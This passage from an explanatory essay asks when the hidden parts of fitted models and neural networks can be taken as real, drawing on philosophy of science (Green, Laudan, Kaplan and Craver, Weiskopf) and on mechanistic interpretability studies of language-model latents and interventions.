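The results also do not show why length predicts the disease. Goodfire acknowledges that the link may reflect the disease itself or an artefact of how the data were collected. For example, if patients' blood had stood longer before processing, white blood cells could have broken open and released longer pieces of DNA. Goodfire adds that establishing the mechanism would take laboratory experiments.

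Examining Pleiades gave the researchers a reason to try fragment length as a marker. It was already used in research on detecting cancer, but they say nobody had systematically studied it for Alzheimer's. Whether the marker works can now be tested without the model. Goodfire said that work on larger groups was under way. The most useful study would compare several hundred new patients and healthy people, with all their blood handled the same way and the 11 measures unchanged.

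## What a good fit shows about a model's parts

Doctors can test fragment length in new patients without using Pleiades. But most opaque components exist only inside a model, and often the main evidence for them is that the model works. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades about how strong that evidence is.

### Unit 123

In 1998 the neural networks that psychologists fitted to human behaviour had dozens or hundreds of units. Christopher Green, in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, compares them with older theories whose unobserved parts each had a specific job. Gregor Mendel could not see genes, but each gene in his theory accounted for a particular trait. Similarly, removing the rule ATTACH-NOUN from one computer model of grammar stops the model from attaching nouns to noun phrases, so it produces ungrammatical sentences. Green asks what justifies including,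 say, "unit 123" in a network. He thinks the right answer is probably "No reason in particular", because the network would do about as well without it.

The number of units is just as arbitrary. If a network with 326 units predicts people's behaviour, that doesn't show that the mind has 326 corresponding parts, since 325 or 350 units might have worked equally well.

Green imagines a historian who trains a network on past uprisings. The inputs describe the economy, public morale and popular political ideas, and the outputs are possible outcomes, such as a revolution or a failed revolt. Between them are 72 hidden units, which the historian calls a distributed representation of the situation. The network gets the outcomes right, but this does not show that revolutions involve 72 of anything. The historian has also learned little about what causes revolutions, because the units do not stand for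 leaders, parties or anything else a historian could study.

Even when a model answers new cases correctly, we may still not know what its parts do. In *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, Green (2001) describes LOGINET2, a network he trained on 80 per cent of the standard transformations of propositional logic. It got the other 20 per cent right without further training, but he could not describe in logical terms what its hidden units did.

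Green distinguishes a network's units from atoms, which physicists also posited in enormous numbers before anyone could see them. Atoms are ordinary material objects, only very small, so anyone who could look closely enough at a piece of matter would find them, but nobody knows where in a mind to look for unit 123. The only solution he sees is to treat units as literal models of brain cells and give them only the properties that brain cells have. Most networks would fail that test. For example, a typical unit excites some units and inhibits others, which few cells in a mammal's brain do.

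Green's answer leaves out that physicists came to accept atoms through independent lines of evidence rather than by looking at them. By 1913 the French physicist Jean Perrin had collected more than a dozen ways of calculating how many molecules a standard amount of a substance contains, using evidence as different as the jiggling of particles in water and the blue of the sky. The results roughly agreed, and that agreement was more useful than knowing where to look. This history still supports Green's main point, because unit 123 had no such independent evidence.

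His objection applies to a network that someone offers as a theory of the mind. If the question is how the network itself works, unit 123 certainly exists, and a researcher can switch it off to find out whether it matters.

### Two replies to Green

In *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, Goldsmith (1998) replied to Green that the theory consists of scientists' ideas, which they use networks to work out and test. Goldsmith argued that no single unit needs a justification because those ideas concern how whole networks behave.

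His main example is a model of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage. People with it make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and errors based on how a word looks. David Plaut and Tim Shallice varied a reading network's number of units, connections and training procedure, then damaged each version. The same mixture of errors kept appearing. All the versions had attractors, stable patterns of activity that a network settles into from similar starting patterns. Each familiar meaning had its own attractor, and damage could make a word settle into the wrong one.

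This is a good answer to the complaint about the number of units. An attractor that appears across many designs is a better candidate for a real mechanism than a grid unit that appears with only one kind of target. But attractors now need the justification Green wanted for unit 123. The experiments show that networks with attractors can make these errors, but not that people make them for the same reason. Goldsmith accepts that such theories must face the usual tests, including new predictions.

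In a different reply, Robert French and Axel Cleeremans said they expected a network's size, connections and learning rules to become clear as researchers placed more detailed constraints on what the network must do. In the ab = 6 example, learning that a + b = 5 would narrow the values to 2 and 3, but we still could not tell which is which.

As with the two small adding networks, constraints on outputs alone, however many, cannot determine what the hidden units do. Data on how people learn, how long they take and what errors they make after brain damage could help more, because networks with the same outputs may differ in these ways.

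### Successful theories with false parts

Scientific realists believe that most of the unobserved things in successful theories are real. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave their best-known argument in 1975, when he wrote that realism is the only philosophy that does not make the success of science a miracle. The argument is strongest for new predictions. A modeller can adjust a fiction until it fits known data, but it would be surprising if the fiction then correctly predicted something new.

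In 1981 Larry Laudan replied with a list of theories that had succeeded even though their central parts did not exist. One was the theory that heat is a weightless fluid called caloric. Isaac Newton's formula for the speed of sound gives about 280 metres per second in air at 0°C, but the measured speed is about 331. Pierre-Simon Laplace, who believed in caloric, thought the difference arose because a sound wave compresses the air and releases caloric, which warms the air and makes it springier. His correction multiplies Newton's speed by the square root of the ratio between two heat capacities of air. That ratio is about 1.4, which gives the right speed.

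The list also included the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory assumed an ether. Siméon Denis Poisson worked out that if the theory was right, the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. He considered this an objection, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

Many realists argue that a successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory that it depends on. Laplace's prediction of the speed of sound depended on the fact that air warms up when a wave compresses it too quickly for the heat to escape, but not on whether heat is a fluid. Fresnel's prediction about light depended on waves adding together and canceling out, but not on what carried them.

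A researcher can change one part of a fitted model and recalculate the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, its success is no evidence for that part. For example, Hodgkin and Huxley's calculated impulse did not depend on their four particles, but their prediction of a gating current did depend on a moving charge. Because researchers can run this test, fitted models are less open to critics' objection that it is easy to pick out the important parts once we know which ones were false.

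### How much to change one's mind

Probability theory gives a rule for weighing such evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if real) / P(evidence if artefact)

The odds are the probability that the component is real divided by the probability that it is an artefact. If the probability that it is real is 0.2, the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P(evidence if real) is how likely the evidence would be if the component were real.

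Suppose a researcher thinks a component has a 0.2 chance of being real. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Evidence | Chance if real | Chance if artefact | Probability that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0.20 |
| The model fits well | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| A new prediction then succeeds | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| Or the new prediction fails | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.06 |

In the second row, the odds are 0.25 × 0.9/0.8 = 0.28, a probability of 0.22. The good fit makes little difference because the modeller chose the component to fit the data, so an artefact would probably fit too. In the third row, the odds are 0.28 × 0.8/0.1 = 2.25, a probability of 0.69. It would take about 18 good fits to match this one prediction, and they would have to be independent of each other, which repeated fits to similar data are not.

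The rule applies even to evidence that was known before the theory. Astronomers had already measured the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit when Einstein calculated it, but the match was still strong evidence because a false theory with so little room for adjustment would probably have given the wrong figure.

The hardest number to estimate is usually the chance of seeing the evidence if the component is an artefact. One guide is the share of an untrained network's components that pass the same test.

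The probability that a component is real also depends on the prior, which the argument from miracles leaves out, as P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender pointed out in 2004. If only 1 candidate in 100 is real, the successful prediction in the table would raise the probability from 0.01 to 0.07, so most candidates that passed would still be artefacts. A researcher who searches thousands of neurons or latents for interesting ones may well be in this position.

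The rule also requires a precise claim. A researcher who asks only whether Hodgkin and Huxley's exponent is "real" can easily mistake evidence that several parts must move first for evidence that there are exactly four.

### Must the parts match a mechanism?

Kaplan and Craver (2011) set a stricter standard in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, arguing that a model in neuroscience explains something only if its elements plausibly map onto those of the mechanism. Otherwise, it only redescribes what happens.

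One of their examples is a model of finger movements. If you wag both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up, they suddenly switch to moving as mirror images. The model describes this with

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here φ is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 180° for parallel movement and 0° for mirror-image movement. The numbers a and b are adjustable, and parallel movement is stable only while b is more than a quarter of a. If b/a falls below a quarter as the fingers speed up, the equation reproduces the switch to mirror-image movement. But φ describes the fingers, and a and b do not stand for any identified part of the nervous system, so Kaplan and Craver do not count the model as an explanation.

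Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, objects that some models explain by leaving out the mechanism. Such a model can explain why systems with different parts behave alike by showing that the differences do not affect the behavior. If Ross is right, the mapping requirement is too strict as a general rule about explanation. It still makes sense for claims that a particular part is real, because a model that works regardless of the details cannot be evidence for any of them.

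In *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, Weiskopf defends models that divide the mind into functions, such as separate memory stores, without specifying where in the brain they are. Such models can still describe real causes. Similarly, a central bank influences the economy by setting the rate at which other banks borrow, and economists can understand the effect without knowing where the bank is.

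Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver objected that, without a link to physical components, there is no clear way to tell real parts from arbitrary divisions. Weiskopf answers that psychologists can use other tests. A real part should have stable properties and exist under normal conditions. Researchers should also be able to detect it by several independent methods and to change what it does.

Weiskopf applies these tests to the phonological loop, the part of Alan Baddeley's model of working memory that briefly stores the sounds of words. People find it harder to remember "man, cat, map, cab, can" than "pit, day, cow, sup, pen", because the words in the first list sound alike. Similar meanings have no such effect. If people keep repeating another word while they read the list, the similar sounds stop making a difference. In the model, this happens because people use silent speech to turn written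 words into sounds, and repeating another word prevents it. Speech in an unfamiliar language also makes it harder to remember written digits, as if it entered the same store.

This is much better evidence than anyone had for unit 123, because several kinds of experiment affect memory in ways that point to one store. Some of it may be weaker than it seems, because psychologists added components to the model in response to experiments like these, and a result that led them to add a component cannot also count as a new prediction.

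Weiskopf also warns against treating every detail of a computer model as a claim about the mind. A psychologist who writes a simulation in the programming language LISP is not claiming that the brain uses LISP commands. Modellers can avoid confusion by stating which parts are supposed to have counterparts in the mind, ideally before they test the model.

### Do a deep network's parts stand for anything in the world?

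In 2022, the philosopher Florian Boge raised a more basic doubt about deep networks. Scientists usually decide what each symbol in an equation stands for. The same equation can describe a mass bouncing on a spring or a chemical whose concentration rises and falls, but in each case its symbols have definite meanings, such as the amount of friction in the case of the spring. Training sets a network's weights automatically, and no one gives them a meaning. On this view, only people's interpretation of the inputs and outputs connects the network to the world.

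Boge (2024) argued in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that some parts of a network can function similarly to human concepts. The network may even have such parts for features that scientists have not recognized.

Other philosophers have compared networks to highly simplified models, which can represent something without resembling it closely. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) concludes that scientists can justifiably claim at most this kind of representation for networks. The evidence does not support a general belief that a network's units or layers each represent some aspect of the target system.

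Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, thinks even this comparison is too generous to most networks, because scientists reason with the parts of a simplified model but usually just run a network and read the output. Kieval adds that interpretability methods mainly explain the network, which may not give people a usable account of the phenomenon it predicts. If scientists use what they know about a phenomenon to choose the network's design, they have some reason, though not a conclusive one, to think that the network has learned something general about the phenomenon.

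These are good reasons not to assume that a unit stands for something in the world, but a particular unit still may. For instance, nobody assigned a meaning in advance to the protein model's latent for the Nudix box. Researchers proposed one afterwards and compared it with databases that biologists had built without the model.

### Familiar names

Giving a variable a meaning in advance does not guarantee that it has that meaning. John Wentworth makes this point in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. A small causal model might have variables called "season", "sprinkler", "rain", "wet pavement" and "slippery pavement", with arrows from causes to effects. The calculations do not use these names, even though the names make the model look easy to understand. With different names, the same model could describe how the season affects room temperature and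 exercise, which affect how well someone sleeps and, in turn, how well they work.

A variable's name is useful if it records where the numbers came from. If a sensor on the tap measures whether the sprinkler is on, the variable "sprinkler" is reliably connected to the sprinkler. But if the modeller infers the variable's values from how wet the pavement is in dry weather, they may also reflect water from a street-cleaning lorry. Turning off the sprinkler would expose the mistake, because the variable would sometimes stay high.

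One commenter agreed with Wentworth's argument but called the title too strong. It is much easier to work out what 5 unlabelled quantities mean than 5,000, so a small model may well be easier to interpret than a network. But someone still has to check what the quantities mean, and people are tempted to skip that check when the names are familiar.

### What each test supports

Researchers who study a network's own computation can make weak or strong claims about a feature. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels.

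| Level | Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The network's activity contains information about the feature | A decoder predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the activity |
| 2. Accessibility | A certain kind of decoder can read the feature accurately | The decoder's error is below a stated limit |
| 3. Identification | Researchers have found the feature's own direction | A method recovers the direction, apart from its order, sign and scale |
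| 4. Functional substitution | A reconstruction can replace the original activity | The network behaves the same after the replacement |
| 5. Causal deployment | The network uses the feature in the way researchers claim | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the expected pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation describes how the network works | It predicts the effects of changes that researchers did not use to build it |

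A claim at a higher level does not always imply the claims below it, so each needs its own evidence. Choosing the parts to test is also difficult. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes dividing a network into interpretable parts as a core open problem.

Decoding supports the first two levels. Wes Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that detected French text. Removing one raised the loss by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2 per cent in a model with 6.9 billion, so the larger model hardly depended on its neuron.

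Recovering a direction does not show that the network uses it either. Dan Braun and colleagues compared an ordinary sparse autoencoder with one also trained to preserve the language model's output. The ordinary one had 593 latents near a direction in which activity varied greatly, while the other had two. Replacing the activity along this direction with values from other inputs, at every token but the first, barely changed the model's output.

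Substitution tests what the network does after the replacement, but two different computations can produce the same result. When Braun's team trained autoencoders only to preserve the output, different random seeds produced different latents, and the computation took a different route through later layers. A successful substitution therefore supports level 4, but researchers need further evidence to claim that the latents match the network's own features.

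Interventions give the best evidence that a network uses something. Joshua Engels and co-workers found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. When they changed the activity in the plane that contains the circle, the models' answers to two kinds of calendar question changed. This is good evidence that the models use the plane, but weaker evidence that the circle is a single feature, because a circle can also appear when a layer represents several correlated features in few dimensions.

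Even at the highest level, the claim concerns only the network and not the world it models.

### Why an intervention may not generalise

An intervention shows how a particular change affects a particular measure, usually averaged over a set of prompts. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often draw broader conclusions than that.

Suppose a language model refuses a request whenever signal A or signal B is active. B is inactive on all the prompts researchers test. Turning A on makes the model refuse, and turning it off makes the model comply, so they conclude that A is the refusal mechanism. Later they try a new kind of harmful request that activates both signals. The model still refuses when they turn A off, because B is active. A is sufficient for refusal, but it is necessary only when B is inactive.

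Joshi and colleagues cite similar failures in real models. Some edits to a model's knowledge stop working when someone rephrases the question, and steering can become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Steering can also change several things at once. If the sentiment and topic of a text always change together in the training data, no one can tell from those data which of the two a direction represents. For comparison, Joshi and colleagues describe two iron filings that look and weigh the same, although only one is magnetized. It takes a magnet to tell them apart.

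Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers to see how often researchers go beyond their evidence. About half of the claims could mean something stronger than the methods supported. This figure is rough because it partly depends on treating common words such as "encodes" as causal claims.

Some questions about a single case are easier to answer for networks than for brains, because a neuroscientist cannot return a brain to exactly the same state and repeat a moment without one signal. With a network, a researcher can run the same prompt twice, setting one component's output to zero the second time, and see whether the answer changes. The result may differ for another prompt, or if the researcher replaces the output with an average value instead of zero.

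Testing more prompts helps most when the explanations predict different results. If A is the only refusal mechanism, removing it should stop the model from refusing any harmful request. If a second mechanism, B, also causes refusals, only prompts that activate B can test this prediction, and one would be enough to refute it.

### When checking is not worth the cost

Checking every part of a large model is rarely practical. According to Shi and colleagues, about 12 million of the 34 million latents that Anthropic fitted to Claude 3 Sonnet were ever active. Testing only the active ones, one at a time and at a minute each, would take 23 years. Parts can also compensate for each other, so researchers may need to remove them in combination. 12 million latents form about 72 trillion pairs. Computers can run many tests at once, but people still have to decide what to test and whether the results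 make sense.

Some uses of a model do not require understanding its parts. A neural network called SPINN helped astronomers discover four pulsars, stars that send out regular pulses of radio waves. The astronomers confirmed the pulsars with further observations, so they did not need to know what the network's units stood for. Kieval notes that a network can be useful even if its internal workings have no meaningful connection to the phenomenon it predicts.

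Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a similar view of its own methods, judging them by how well they work on practical test tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test and fail elsewhere. The imaginary X-ray network predicts pneumonia well until the hospital changes its labels. Doctors who confirm every diagnosis by other means will notice when the network fails, but doctors who rely on it need to know beforehand that it depends on the labels.

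Researchers who cannot check every latent can check a random sample. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen latents pass a good test, probably between 50 and 70 per cent of all the latents would pass. A reasonable starting estimate is therefore that an untested latent has a 60 per cent chance of passing. Anyone who plans to rely on a particular latent, for example to diagnose a disease, should still test that one.
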